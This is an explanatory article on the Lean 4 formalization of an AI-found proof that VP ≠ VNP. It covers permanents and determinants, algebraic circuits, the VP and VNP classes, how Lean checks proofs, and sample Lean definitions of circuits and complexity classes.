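# The Lean 4 formalization of Claude's proof that VP ≠ VNP

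## The VP versus VNP problem and what a Lean proof is

VP ≠ VNP is a theorem of algebraic complexity theory, the study of how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute a polynomial. Leslie Valiant conjectured it in 1979. On 23 November 2026, the AI company Anthropic released a paper with a proof found by one of its Claude models, and a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. The theorem concerns the determinant and the permanent of a matrix, which have almost the same formula. The determinant has a short computation, but the permanent doesn't, except in number systems where 1 + 1 = 0.

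### Two formulas that differ only in their signs

Take a square table of numbers with n rows and n columns, and write a(i,j) for the entry in row i and column j. Pick one entry from each row without using any column twice, and multiply the n entries together. Each such pick amounts to a permutation σ of the numbers 1 to n, where σ(i) is the column picked in row i. The permanent is the sum of these products over all permutations:

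per(A) = Σ a(1,σ(1)) · a(2,σ(2)) ⋯ a(n,σ(n))

The determinant is the same sum with a sign in front of each product, plus if σ takes an even number of swaps and minus if it takes an odd number:

det(A) = Σ sgn(σ) · a(1,σ(1)) · a(2,σ(2)) ⋯ a(n,σ(n))

For the 2×2 matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the only two picks are 1 with 4 and 2 with 3. The determinant is 1·4 − 2·3 = −2, and the permanent is 1·4 + 2·3 = 10.

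Adding up all the products is impractical for large matrices, because there are n! of them, a 33-digit number when n is 30. Gaussian elimination computes the determinant without this sum. It subtracts multiples of one row from another until only zeros remain below the diagonal. These subtractions don't change the determinant, which is then the product of the diagonal entries. In the example, subtracting three times the first row from the second gives the rows (1, 2) and (0, −2), so the determinant is −2. The same step changes the permanent from 10 to −2, so elimination doesn't work for the permanent.

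The best general methods for computing the permanent use a formula that Ryser published in 1963. It multiplies the row sums together, then does the same for each way of deleting columns, adding the product if the number of deleted columns is even and subtracting it if odd. For the example, this gives 3·7 − 2·4 − 1·3 = 10. The number of column subsets doubles with each new column, and Bürgisser (2024), in *Completeness classes in algebraic complexity theory*, gives the size of the expression as about n²·2ⁿ.

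### Circuits, VP and VNP

A computation here is an algebraic circuit, which builds a polynomial from variables and constants by addition and multiplication. Each gate in the circuit adds or multiplies two things the circuit already has, and its result can be reused. The constants can be any elements of the field, meaning the number system in use (the rational or complex numbers, say). The size of the circuit is the number of gates, and constants don't add to the size. The 2×2 permanent ad + bc takes three gates. The determinant ad − bc takes a fourth in the obvious circuit, to multiply bc by the constant −1.

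A circuit can reuse intermediate results, which greatly reduces the number of operations. It can compute x⁸ in three gates by squaring three times in succession, while an expression with every factor written out needs seven multiplications. *Algebraic Complexity Classes* (Mahajan, 2013) uses repeated squaring to show why circuit size alone is too generous a measure. After n squarings the circuit has produced x^(2ⁿ), and even at x = 2 the value has more than 2ⁿ binary digits, too many to write down in reasonable time. The definition of an easy polynomial therefore has to limit the degree as well as the circuit size.

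"Short" means little for a single polynomial, so the definitions use families, which are sequences f₁, f₂, f₃, … such as the determinants of all sizes. VP is the set of families in which the number of variables, the degree and the size of the smallest circuit for fₙ all stay below some fixed power of n (plus a constant). *A primer on the closure of algebraic complexity classes under factoring* (2025) points out that the circuits for different n need not be related, so no single method has to produce them all.

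Textbooks state the degree condition in different ways. Mahajan bounds the degree directly. Bürgisser requires the two inputs of every multiplication gate to come from subcircuits that share no gates, which rules out repeated squaring and keeps the degree below the size plus two. Both versions define the same class, because any circuit can be rebuilt in the second form with its size growing by a factor of roughly the degree.

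The determinant is in VP, but Gaussian elimination alone does not show this, because it divides and has to look for a nonzero entry to divide by, and a circuit can do neither. Strassen found a general way to remove divisions, which yields a circuit of size about n⁵. Berkowitz's 1984 algorithm avoids division from the start. It computes the characteristic polynomial det(tI − A), whose constant term is the determinant up to sign. The algorithm strips off the first row and column, computes the characteristic polynomial of the smaller matrix, and then combines the results using only additions and multiplications. In the example, the smaller matrix is the single entry 4, with characteristic polynomial t − 4, and the combination is (t − 1)(t − 4) − 2·3 = t² − 5t − 2, whose constant term is −2. Bürgisser gives the circuit size for such methods as about n⁴, over any field.

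VNP is the larger class. A family (fₙ) belongs to it if there is a family (gₙ) in VP with

fₙ(x) = Σ gₙ(x, e), summed over all e in {0,1}ᵐ

where m, the number of extra variables, is at most polynomial in n. Each term of the sum is easy to compute, but there are 2ᵐ terms. Every VP family is also in VNP, since one can take m = 0.

The permanent is in VNP, and Mahajan writes out the sum that shows it. The extra variables form an n×n table Y of zeros and ones, which marks a choice of entries. The polynomial g is a product of three parts:

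- the product over all rows of the sum of that row of Y, which is zero if some row has no mark;
- the product of 1 − Y(i,j)·Y(k,l) over all pairs of different positions in the same row or column, which is zero if two marks share a line;
- the product over all rows i of the sum of Y(i,j)·x(i,j), which multiplies the marked entries together.

If Y marks exactly one entry in each row and column, the first two parts equal 1 and the third is one of the permanent's products. For every other Y, the whole expression is 0. In the 2×2 case, 14 of the 16 tables give 0, and the other two give ad and bc. Computing the polynomial g takes only about n³ operations.

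### Valiant's conjecture and the completeness of the permanent

Valiant conjectured that VP and VNP differ over every field. He also proved that over any field in which 1 + 1 is not 0, the conjecture comes down to a question about a single family, the permanent, because the permanent is VNP-complete. This means that one can obtain every other VNP family from it by substituting variables and constants for the variables of a permanent of at most polynomially larger size. Substitution is a very weak operation. From x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ one can get y₁ + y₂ by setting x₁ to y₁, x₃ to y₂, and both x₂ and x₄ to 1, or 2y² by setting all four to y, but no substitution will give a polynomial with three terms.

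Valiant's proof treats a matrix as a network of weighted arrows between n points, so that each permutation corresponds to a way of covering all the points with separate loops. Given a polynomial g that has a formula (a circuit that never reuses an intermediate result) of size less than s, the proof builds a network whose permanent is the sum of g over all 0/1 values of the extra variables. An extra variable may occur in many places in g, and all its occurrences must take the same value. Valiant enforces this with a gadget of three additional points, which couples two arrows so that only the coverings that use both or neither contribute to the total. In Bürgisser's version, the matrix has 6s rows. Formulas are enough because Valiant showed that VNP stays the same if gₙ is restricted to families with small formulas.

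So a polynomial-size circuit for the permanent would give one for everything in VNP, and in these fields VP ≠ VNP is equivalent to the permanent having no polynomial-size circuits. The new proof gives an explicit lower bound on the size of circuits for the n×n permanent, larger than any power of n. VP ≠ VNP also limits how permanents can be written as determinants, which is the consequence Valiant's original work had in view. The 2×2 permanent ad + bc is the determinant of the matrix with rows (a, −b) and (c, d). Aaronson (2026) explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the size of the determinant needed for the n×n permanent grows faster than any polynomial in n, even if its entries can be any affine functions of the original ones (sums of constant multiples of them, plus a constant).

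### Where 1 + 1 = 0

A field has characteristic 2 if 1 + 1 = 0 in it. The smallest such field has two elements, 0 and 1. In any field of characteristic 2, −1 = 1, so the signs in the determinant make no difference and the permanent equals the determinant. In the example, −2 and 10 are both even, so both become 0. Over these fields, the permanent is therefore in VP by Berkowitz's algorithm and cannot be used to separate VP from VNP.

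This does not make VP equal to VNP in characteristic 2, because the completeness theorem fails there as well. The gadget that couples two arrows has weights of ½ and −½, which do not exist when 2 equals 0. Characteristic 2 needs a complete family that does not depend on dividing by 2.

Valiant had one in the same 1979 paper. The Hamiltonian cycle polynomial keeps only those products of the permanent whose permutation is a single loop through all n points. For n = 3 the permanent has six products, and the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial has two:

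x(1,2)·x(2,3)·x(3,1) + x(1,3)·x(3,2)·x(2,1)

*Testing Equivalence to the Hamiltonian Cycle Polynomial* (Dewan, 2026) states that the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial is VNP-complete over every field, by a proof that does not use the permanent, and that researchers now usually choose it when they want a result for all fields at once. A proof of Valiant's full conjecture can therefore use the permanent except in characteristic 2, where it needs the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial or another that is VNP-complete there.

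### Why P versus NP remains open

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, and NP is the class of those whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Proving VP ≠ VNP does not prove P ≠ NP. Bürgisser notes that VP = VNP over the two-element field would make P and NP equal in their "nonuniform" form, where each input length may have its own circuit, so a proof of P ≠ NP in that form would also prove VP ≠ VNP over that field. In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains that VNP adds up solutions instead of asking whether one exists, so the theorem's true Boolean counterpart is about counting problems and AND-OR-NOT circuits of small depth. The theorem does not prove even that weaker counterpart, because an algebraic circuit has to produce the right polynomial using only addition and multiplication,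 while an ordinary program can manipulate the bits of its input in any way and could find shortcuts that no algebraic circuit has. Fortnow considers P versus NP still "far out of reach". Aaronson raised his confidence in P ≠ NP from 95% to 96% on the news.

### What a Lean proof is

Mathematicians write proofs for other mathematicians and skip steps that those readers can fill in. Lean is a programming language and proof assistant for writing theorems and proofs that a computer can check, and a Lean proof can't skip any steps. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, a Lean proof is also harder to write because, of the centuries of published work available to a paper, it can cite only the small fraction that somebody has already put into Lean. Most of that fraction is in Mathlib, the community's main library of formalized mathematics. Mathlib has fewer than roughly 2.6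 million lines, based on The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, which describes a Lean proof of some 13 million lines as more than five times as long.

A Lean file consists largely of definitions and theorems. Here is one of each, about the 2×2 permanent:

```lean
-- An illustration, not code from Anthropic's development
def perm2 (a b c d : Nat) : Nat := a * d + b * c

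theorem perm2_transpose (a b c d : Nat) :
    perm2 a b c d = perm2 a c b d := by
  unfold perm2
  rw [Nat.mul_comm b c]
```

The definition introduces `perm2`, which takes four natural numbers (`Nat`) and returns ad + bc. The theorem has a name, a statement, and then a proof after the word `by`. The statement is that swapping b and c, which exchanges the matrix's rows and columns, leaves the permanent unchanged for any four numbers. The first step of the proof replaces `perm2` with its definition, so the goal becomes ad + bc = ad + cb. The second step turns bc into cb, using an existing theorem that the order in which natural numbers are multiplied doesn't matter. Both sides are then identical, and Lean closes the proof.

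Those two lines are instructions that Lean follows to build a longer expression. Every expression in Lean has a type. The type of 3, for example, is `Nat`. A statement is also a type, and a proof of the statement is an expression of that type, so Lean can check a proof mechanically by checking the expression's type. The part of Lean that does this is the kernel, which the book *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes as the minimum machinery needed to build expressions of Lean's logic and test them. The kernel accepts or rejects the finished expression regardless of who or what wrote it. A badly chosen instruction can make a proof fail, but it cannot get a false theorem accepted if the kernel is sound.

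An axiom in Lean is a statement accepted without proof. Ordinary Lean mathematics uses three, which are listed in the Lean reference manual. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other, `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type known to have one, and `Quot.sound` lets one treat related objects as equal after grouping them together. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on, including those it inherits from other theorems. A university course note, *Can you prove that a proof doesn’t use a specific axiom?* (2026), gives two examples. The theorem that a + b = b + a for natural numbers uses no axioms, while a short proof that every statement is either true or false uses all three.

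The same command exposes unfinished work. Someone writing a long proof can put the word `sorry` where an argument is missing, and Lean will continue with a warning. `sorry` uses a further axiom, `sorryAx`, from which anything follows. The command therefore lists `sorryAx` for any theorem that depends on a gap, however deep the gap is in the files the theorem relies on.

Lean does not check whether a definition matches the concept it is named after. Suppose someone had typed a minus sign instead of the plus in `perm2`. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the function would then return 0 instead of 10, because subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at 0. This function would compute neither the permanent nor the determinant, but the theorem about swapping b and c would still be true, and the kernel would accept the same two-line proof. Lean certifies only the formal statement,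 which is the theorem as written together with every definition it depends on. For VP ≠ VNP, those definitions include circuits, families and both classes.

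## What Anthropic released and which libraries it builds on

Anthropic released the proof through formal-math, its public GitHub repository. Faisal (2026), in *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*, describes a 70-page paper, "VP ≠ VNP over every field", and a Lean 4 formalization with 324 files and roughly 73,000 lines. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), puts the release at 05:43 on 24 November in Beijing, which was the afternoon of 23 November in the United States.

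The paper's author line is "CLAUDE · ANTHROPIC" and names no person. Faisal reports that Anthropic credits the proof, the paper and the Lean code to an internal research version of Claude, and that its staff helped with the presentation. The company did not disclose which version this was, how long it ran or how much computing power it used, according to Antipov (2026), in *VP ≠ VNP. Искусственный интеллект Claude претендует на решение 47-летней математической загадки*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what the proof cost or how many failed attempts came before it.

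新智元 counts more than a hundred references in the paper. The oldest is a 1918 article by Hardy and Ramanujan, and one of the newest is a manuscript from OpenAI. Anything the argument borrows from them must be either in a library that the Lean code imports or in the 324 files.

### The folder and its files

The formal-math repository has a separate folder for each result. This theorem's folder, vp-vnp, contains a README, the paper and the Lean code. Another folder, eth, contains the paper and Lean proof for Anthropic's October refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long it takes to solve certain logic puzzles. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes from that paper. Anthropic's much larger proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has its own repository.

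The 324 files average about 225 lines each. A Lean file begins by importing other files, whose definitions and theorems it can then use. Lean forbids circular imports, so the files of any project form layers. Definitions must come before the theorems that mention them, and lemmas (intermediate theorems) must come before the final theorem they help prove.

To find out what the code proves, a reader can start with the final theorem, look up each term in its statement, then look up the terms in those definitions, and so on until reaching Mathlib. The reader can skip the lemmas, which make up the bulk of the code in most formalizations, because Lean has checked them and they cannot change what the final statement means.

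Some of the code in a large Lean development may go unused in the final proof. In the Fermat project, Anthropic counts 30,300 theorems that Claude proved and 29,500 that the final proof used, which leaves about 800 unused. An unused lemma is harmless because removing it would not change the final theorem or its proof. Aaronson still expects people to seize on unused Lean code as a reason to call the VP ≠ VNP proof fallacious.

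### The paper's theorems and their Lean counterparts

The separation of VP from VNP follows from a lower bound on circuit size. For the permanent of an m×m matrix, the paper's bound is

size > m^(c·(log m)^(1/3))

for some positive constant c and all sufficiently large m, over every field in which 1 + 1 is not 0. Since m is 2^(log m), with logarithms to base 2, the right-hand side is also 2^(c·(log m)^(4/3)), which is the form that Fortnow gives on Computational Complexity. The exponent of m keeps growing, so the bound eventually passes every fixed power of m, but it does so slowly. If c were 1, it would overtake m³ only when m exceeded 2²⁷, or about 134 million. Even so, the improvement is large. For more than forty years, nobody had proved a lower bound for the permanent better than the order of m²·log m.

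The paper proves the same bound for the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial over every field. That bound alone is enough to prove VP ≠ VNP, because this polynomial is in VNP over every field. The permanent's bound settles Valiant's original question about writing permanents as determinants.

Both bounds extend to approximating circuits in the paper. An approximating circuit has a parameter ε, and computes the polynomial only in the limit as ε goes to zero. Its constants can depend on ε and can include 1/ε. The limit can make a computation shorter. For example, the expression

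((x + εy)³ − x³) / ε = 3x²y + 3εxy² + ε²y³

tends to 3x²y, so two cubes are enough to approximate 3x²y. Two cubes of linear expressions in x and y never give it exactly, whatever constants multiply them (in ordinary number systems, where 3 isn't 0).

An ordinary circuit is an approximating circuit that doesn't use ε, so a lower bound for approximating circuits also applies to ordinary ones. A lower bound for ordinary circuits may not apply to approximating ones, because a polynomial that is hard to compute exactly might be easy to approximate.

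Fortnow describes the release as a Lean-verified proof of VP ≠ VNP, a theorem about ordinary circuits only. Faisal lists the bound for approximating circuits among the paper's claims, but this does not show that Lean has checked it. To cover that bound, the Lean code would need a separate definition of approximating circuits and a theorem about them. 新智元 notes that OpenAI's paper has a bound of this kind that its Lean code leaves out, so a formalization does not necessarily cover everything in the accompanying paper.

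### Versions and dependencies

A Lean project normally records its dependencies in three files. `lean-toolchain` specifies the version of Lean, a lakefile lists the libraries the project requires, and `lake-manifest.json` pins each library to an exact revision. Mathlib relies on several smaller libraries, such as Batteries, which has general-purpose data structures, and Aesop, which searches for routine proofs. The manifest of any project that uses Mathlib therefore has several entries, even if the project uses no mathematics from elsewhere.

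Pinned versions are especially important for code that nobody updates. Anthropic presents the repository as an unmaintained research artifact and accepts no contributions. In Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), Fortnow recalls from Kevin Hartnett's history of Lean that theorems written for one version could break in the next, and that people constantly had to update the libraries until development settled down. Mathlib's contributors still rename theorems and revise definitions. A proof that stops compiling under a later Mathlib is still correct and will still compile with the pinned versions, but anyone building on Anthropic's definitions may have to repair the code first.

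### What Mathlib supplies

Mathlib already has most of the ordinary algebra in the theorem's statement. Its type `MvPolynomial` consists of polynomials in any collection of variables, with functions for their degree and for substituting one polynomial into another. It also has permutations, finite sums and matrices, along with `Matrix.permanent`, which is the sum over permutations from the start of the previous section. With these, the permanent of an m×m matrix of variables takes one short definition:

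```lean
-- An illustration, not code from Anthropic's development
import Mathlib

noncomputable def perPoly (K : Type) [Field K] (m : ℕ) :
    MvPolynomial (Fin m × Fin m) K :=
  (Matrix.mvPolynomialX (Fin m) (Fin m) K).permanent
```

Here K is any field, and `Fin m × Fin m` is the set of matrix positions, which label the variables. `Matrix.mvPolynomialX` is Mathlib's matrix with a different variable at each position, and the last line takes its permanent. `noncomputable` marks the definition as one for proving theorems, which does not have to run as a program.

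The definition works for all fields, including those of characteristic 2, because Mathlib's definitions of such notions are as general as possible. A Lean theorem about every field can therefore begin with an arbitrary field K, without separate versions for the rational numbers, the complex numbers and the finite fields. The Hamiltonian cycle polynomial takes only a little more work to define. Mathlib can express that a permutation is a single cycle, so one can restrict the permanent's sum to the permutations that form one cycle through all the points.

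Mathlib also has the rank of a matrix, which is the number of columns left after discarding, one at a time, any column that is a combination of the others. Rank is a standard tool for proving lower bounds. If every small circuit leads to a matrix of low rank, then a polynomial that leads to a matrix of high rank has no small circuit. In Computational Complexity's one-sentence outline of the new proof, a rank argument handles one of two cases.

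### What Claude had to build

The development has to define several notions from complexity theory, namely algebraic circuits, their size and the classes VP and VNP, and prove their basic properties, such as that the permanent belongs to VNP. The previous section described a polynomial g that detects whether a table of zeros and ones marks exactly one entry in each row and column. A reader can easily see that g has a small circuit, but the Lean proof has to construct the circuit, prove that it computes g, bound its size, and then prove that the sum over all 2^(n²) tables equals the permanent.

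The proof also needs more specialized tools. By Fortnow's account, it splits the problem into two cases using a variant of the asymptotic spectrum, a theory Strassen developed in the 1980s to study how fast matrices can be multiplied. The rank argument handles one case, and the other uses diagonalization, which constructs an object that differs from every item on a list in at least one place. Mathlib defines rank and has many results about it, but the link between rank and circuits and the construction of an object that no small circuit computes are specific to this problem.

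Fortnow also notes that the proof uses essentially no algebraic geometry, which spared Claude a great deal of code. Many specialists had expected to need algebraic geometry. Ketan Mulmuley and Milind Sohoni's Geometric Complexity Theory, the best-known programme for separating the permanent from the determinant, relies on it and on representation theory, the study of symmetries through matrices. A proof along those lines could have required formalizing a large body of advanced theory in Lean before the first statement about circuits.

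### Why Fermat's Last Theorem took far more code

Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof is 129 pages long, less than twice the length of the VP ≠ VNP paper. Anthropic reports that Claude, working largely autonomously, took 11 days to produce a Lean version of about 13 million lines. That is almost 180 times as much code as in the VP ≠ VNP proof.

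| | VP ≠ VNP | Fermat's Last Theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Pages in the paper | 70 | 129 |
| Lines of Lean | about 73,000 | about 13 million |
| Lines of Lean per page | about 1,000 | about 100,000 |

At the average pace of the Fermat run, 73,000 lines would take about an hour and a half. This figure illustrates the amount of code, not how long the newer project took, because Claude had to find the proof of VP ≠ VNP, whereas for Fermat it started from a proof that mathematicians had understood for thirty years.

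The de Bruijn factor is the length of a formal proof divided by that of the human proof. If a page of mathematics has about 45 lines, the factor is a little over 20 for VP ≠ VNP and more than 2,000 for Fermat, where the human proof takes 129 pages and the formal one 13 million lines. Most of this gap comes from material outside the two papers. Wiles could cite decades of work on elliptic curves and modular forms, the objects his proof connects, and most of that work was not in any Lean library. The milestones in Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, include part of Barry Mazur's work on elliptic curves, itself a substantial subject. Mathematicians who had begun formalizing the theorem by hand needed an 86-page plan for the first phase alone.

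The VP ≠ VNP proof depends on much less background mathematics. Its main objects are polynomials, finite sums and circuits, and stating the theorem takes only a few definitions on top of Mathlib. It is still hard, but a larger share of the difficulty is in the 70-page proof itself.

This low ratio goes against Fortnow's suspicion in September that the de Bruijn factor was very large for proofs in complexity theory, his field. His example, in Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), is a classic theorem about randomized algorithms whose proof comes down to a single formula. Claude could formalize the probabilistic argument without much trouble. But the proof also assumes that if a computer can run a certain test in polynomial time, it can run the test on several modified inputs and combine the answers in polynomial time too. Fortnow had found this too obvious to mention in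 his earlier write-up, but proving it in Lean requires showing how a Turing machine, the standard model of a computer, carries out each operation on its tape and how many steps that takes. He added later that OpenAI had released a Lean proof of another result about complexity classes, so the obstacle may be smaller than he thought.

Algebraic circuits avoid most of this work because there is no tape or machine to describe, and a circuit's size is just its number of gates. If one circuit computes f with s gates and another computes g with t gates, joining them with an addition gate computes f + g with s + t + 1 gates. The gates for the polynomial that detects valid tables are almost as easy to count. An n×n table has n²(n − 1) pairs of different positions that share a row or column. For each pair, the circuit multiplies the two entries, multiplies the result by −1, adds 1, and multiplies the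 running product by this value, which takes four gates. This part of the circuit therefore needs about 4n³ gates.

Line counts also depend on how the code is written, and they are a poor measure of a theorem's difficulty. OpenAI's paper on VP ≠ VNP is 30 pages long, less than half the length of Anthropic's, but its Lean proof has 440,000 lines, about six times as many as Anthropic's.

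## How circuits, VP and VNP are defined in Lean

The formal statement of VP ≠ VNP depends on seven definitions: a circuit, the polynomial it computes, its size, a family, a polynomial bound, VP and VNP. Mathlib has polynomials but not the rest. *Descriptive Complexity in Lean* (Senellart and Gnatenko, 2026) reports that Mathlib defines no complexity classes, so each project has to write its own definitions and can get them wrong. *Associativity of Multiplication Is Hard for Resolution* (2026), a paper with Lean code generated by Claude, reports that there is no established library for arithmetic circuits either. Its author inspected the project's definitions but warned that they could still be a source of error.

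The code below illustrates a standard way to write each definition, in fewer than fifty lines. It is not from Anthropic's files, which may use other names and encodings.

### A circuit as a list of instructions

One convenient encoding treats a circuit as a numbered list of instructions, each of which adds or multiplies two things.

```lean
-- An illustration, like all the code in this section
import Mathlib
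open MvPolynomial

inductive Operand (K : Type) (v : ℕ) where
  | var   (i : Fin v)
  | const (c : K)
  | gate  (j : ℕ)

inductive Gate (K : Type) (v : ℕ) where
  | add (a b : Operand K v)
  | mul (a b : Operand K v)

structure Circuit (K : Type) (v : ℕ) where
  gates  : List (Gate K v)
  output : Operand K v
```

Here K is the field and v is the number of variables. An `Operand` is a variable (numbered from 0 to v − 1), a constant from K, or the result of gate number j. A `Gate` adds or multiplies two operands. A `Circuit` is a list of gates and an operand that gives the location of the output. The output is an operand rather than always the last gate so that the polynomial x can have a circuit with no gates.

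The next definitions give the polynomial that a circuit computes, and its size.

```lean
variable {K : Type} [Field K] {v : ℕ}

noncomputable def Operand.value (done : List (MvPolynomial (Fin v) K)) :
    Operand K v → MvPolynomial (Fin v) K
  | .var i   => X i
  | .const c => C c
  | .gate j  => done.getD j 0

noncomputable def Gate.value (done : List (MvPolynomial (Fin v) K)) :
    Gate K v → MvPolynomial (Fin v) K
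  | .add a b => a.value done + b.value done
  | .mul a b => a.value done * b.value done

noncomputable def Circuit.poly (c : Circuit K v) : MvPolynomial (Fin v) K :=
  c.output.value
    (c.gates.foldl (fun done g => done ++ [g.value done]) [])

def Circuit.size (c : Circuit K v) : ℕ := c.gates.length
```

The list `done` holds the results of the gates evaluated so far. `Operand.value` turns a variable or a constant into the corresponding polynomial, and looks up the result of a gate in `done`. `Gate.value` adds or multiplies the values of the two operands. `Circuit.poly` starts with an empty list, goes through the gates in order, appends each result, and then looks up the output. The size of a circuit is the length of its list of gates.

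If an instruction refers to a gate that comes later or does not exist, the lookup returns 0. This is harmless because any circuit can already use the constant 0. It also prevents a circuit from running in a loop.

The 2×2 permanent ad + bc takes three gates. With a, b, c and d as variables 0 to 3, the circuit is:

```lean
def perm2Circuit : Circuit ℚ 4 where
  gates := [.mul (.var 0) (.var 3),
            .mul (.var 1) (.var 2),
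            .add (.gate 0) (.gate 1)]
  output := .gate 2

example : perm2Circuit.size = 3 := rfl
```

The last line is a complete proof that the size is 3. `rfl` tells Lean that the two sides become identical once it unfolds the definitions. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the three gates give the following results:

| Gate | Instruction | Polynomial | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | multiply variables 0 and 3 | ad | 4 |
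| 1 | multiply variables 1 and 2 | bc | 6 |
| 2 | add the results of gates 0 and 1 | ad + bc | 10 |

A circuit needs at least three gates to compute the 2×2 permanent. A circuit with s gates has 2s places for operands. Every gate except the final one must fill at least one of these places to affect the output, which leaves at most s + 1 places for variables. The 2×2 permanent has four variables, so s + 1 must be at least 4. The m×m permanent has m² variables, so by the same count it needs at least m² − 1 gates.

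### Trees, graphs and lists

The easiest way to represent an expression in Lean is as a tree, because an inductive type with one constructor per operation is already a type of trees.

```lean
inductive Formula (K : Type) (v : ℕ) where
  | var   (i : Fin v)
  | const (c : K)
  | add   (a b : Formula K v)
  | mul   (a b : Formula K v)
```

This type describes formulas, not circuits. Its `mul` case contains two complete subtrees, so squaring an expression means including it twice.

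Computing x^1024 shows how many gates reuse can save. The list encoding needs ten gates. Gate 0 multiplies x by x, and each of the other nine multiplies the previous result by itself, giving x², x⁴, x⁸ and so on. Ten is the minimum because each gate can at most double the highest degree so far. In a tree, which can't reuse results, the degree is at most the number of leaves, because addition doesn't raise the degree above the larger of the two inputs and multiplication adds the two degrees. A tree for x^1024 therefore needs at least 1,024 leaves, and joining them takes 1,023 gates. In general, x^(2ⁿ) takes n gates with reuse and 2ⁿ − 1 without.

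Naming the intermediate result doesn't avoid the duplication. After `let y := mul x x`, the expression `mul y y` is still mathematically a tree with x in four places, even though the computer may store y only once. A function that counts its gates therefore returns 3 instead of 2.

Textbooks usually define a circuit as a directed graph without cycles. *P versus NP and geometry* (2009) requires each vertex to have either two incoming arrows or none. A Lean version of this definition has to include a proof that the graph has no cycles. Squaring is also awkward, because both arrows come from the same vertex and the simplest encodings of a graph record only whether an arrow joins two vertices. Meiburg (2026), describing a Lean library for Boolean circuits on the Lean community's chat, uses a "layered" circuit instead. In the usual layered design, the gates form rows and each row takes its inputs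 from the row before, so a value needed much later has to be copied forward.

Lists avoid both the cycles and the trouble with squaring, but joining two circuits requires renumbering, which adds the length of the first list to every gate number in the second. Substituting a circuit for a variable works the same way. Srinivas and Irving (2025) discussed substitution on the same chat. Srinivas was working on an unpublished formalization of arithmetic circuits, aimed at proving lower bounds related to VP versus VNP. That formalization handled substitution by numbering placeholders for circuits. Irving's code for arithmetic circuits didn't need substitution.

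*Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (Wesonga, 2026) uses both trees and graphs. It proves that Boolean circuits of any fixed depth (the length of the longest chain of gates) need more than polynomial size to test whether an odd number of their input bits are 1. Wesonga first proves the bound for formulas, then extends it to circuits by copying every shared gate until the circuit is a tree. At a fixed depth, the tree's size is at most a fixed power of the circuit's size. This method would not work for VP circuits, because they have no fixed depth.

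Wesonga's AND and OR gates take any number of inputs, given as a list. Repeated inputs make no difference, because x AND x and x OR x both equal x. An algebraic version of this type would have to count inputs as well as gates toward circuit size, since a single multiplication gate with x listed 1,024 times would compute x^1024.

Conventions for size also vary. Like `Circuit.size` above, *FactorLibrary* (2026) counts only addition and multiplication gates. Wesonga also counts a separate output vertex, which would give the 2×2 permanent a size of 4. These differences don't change which families are in VP, but they can change the constant in an explicit bound.

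### Free constants and equal polynomials

The `const` case accepts any element of the field and adds nothing to the size. *Circuit complexity, proof complexity, and polynomial identity testing* (2014) describes a stricter model, constant-free circuits, which can use only 0, 1 and −1 directly and have to build every other constant with gates, so they cannot produce π. In this model, 1,024 takes five gates: 1 + 1 = 2, 2·2 = 4, 4·4 = 16, 16·16 = 256 and 256·4 = 1,024.

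Free constants make a lower bound stronger, because it then also covers every constant-free circuit. But VP and VNP must treat constants the same way. If only VP had to build its constants, the two classes would differ over the real numbers for a trivial reason, because the family π, π, π, … would be in VNP but not in VP.

A second choice is what it means for a circuit to compute a polynomial. Mathlib's `MvPolynomial` treats two polynomials as equal only if all their coefficients agree. A definition could instead require the circuit and the polynomial to have equal values at every point. This would make no difference over an infinite field, where two different polynomials always differ at some point. Over the two-element field, x^1024 and x are different polynomials with the same values at 0 and 1, so x^1024 would need no gates if only the values had to match.

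Because the theorem covers every field, it matters whether a circuit must compute the polynomial itself or only match its values. In the two-element field, multiplication is AND and addition is exclusive or (1 if exactly one input is 1). With the constant 1, these operations can express any Boolean circuit. If equal values were enough, the theorem over this field would be about ordinary Boolean circuits. For the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial, it would mean that no small Boolean circuit can compute whether a directed graph has an odd number of Hamiltonian cycles. Fortnow notes on Computational Complexity that the new proof gives no technique for separating ordinary complexity classes.

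### Families, VP and VNP

The remaining definitions build on these.

```lean
structure PolyFamily (K : Type) [Field K] where
  vars : ℕ → ℕ
  poly : (n : ℕ) → MvPolynomial (Fin (vars n)) K

def PolyBounded (f : ℕ → ℕ) : Prop :=
  ∃ k, ∀ n, f n ≤ n ^ k + k

def InVP (f : PolyFamily K) : Prop :=
  PolyBounded f.vars ∧
  PolyBounded (fun n => (f.poly n).totalDegree) ∧
  ∃ s : ℕ → ℕ, PolyBounded s ∧
    ∀ n, ∃ c : Circuit K (f.vars n), c.poly = f.poly n ∧ c.size ≤ s n

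noncomputable def fill {m : ℕ} (e : Fin m → Bool) :
    Fin (v + m) → MvPolynomial (Fin v) K :=
  Fin.append X (fun j => if e j then 1 else 0)

def InVNP (f : PolyFamily K) : Prop :=
  ∃ (m : ℕ → ℕ) (g : (n : ℕ) → MvPolynomial (Fin (f.vars n + m n)) K),
    InVP ⟨fun n => f.vars n + m n, g⟩ ∧
    ∀ n, f.poly n = ∑ e : Fin (m n) → Bool, bind₁ (fill e) (g n)
```

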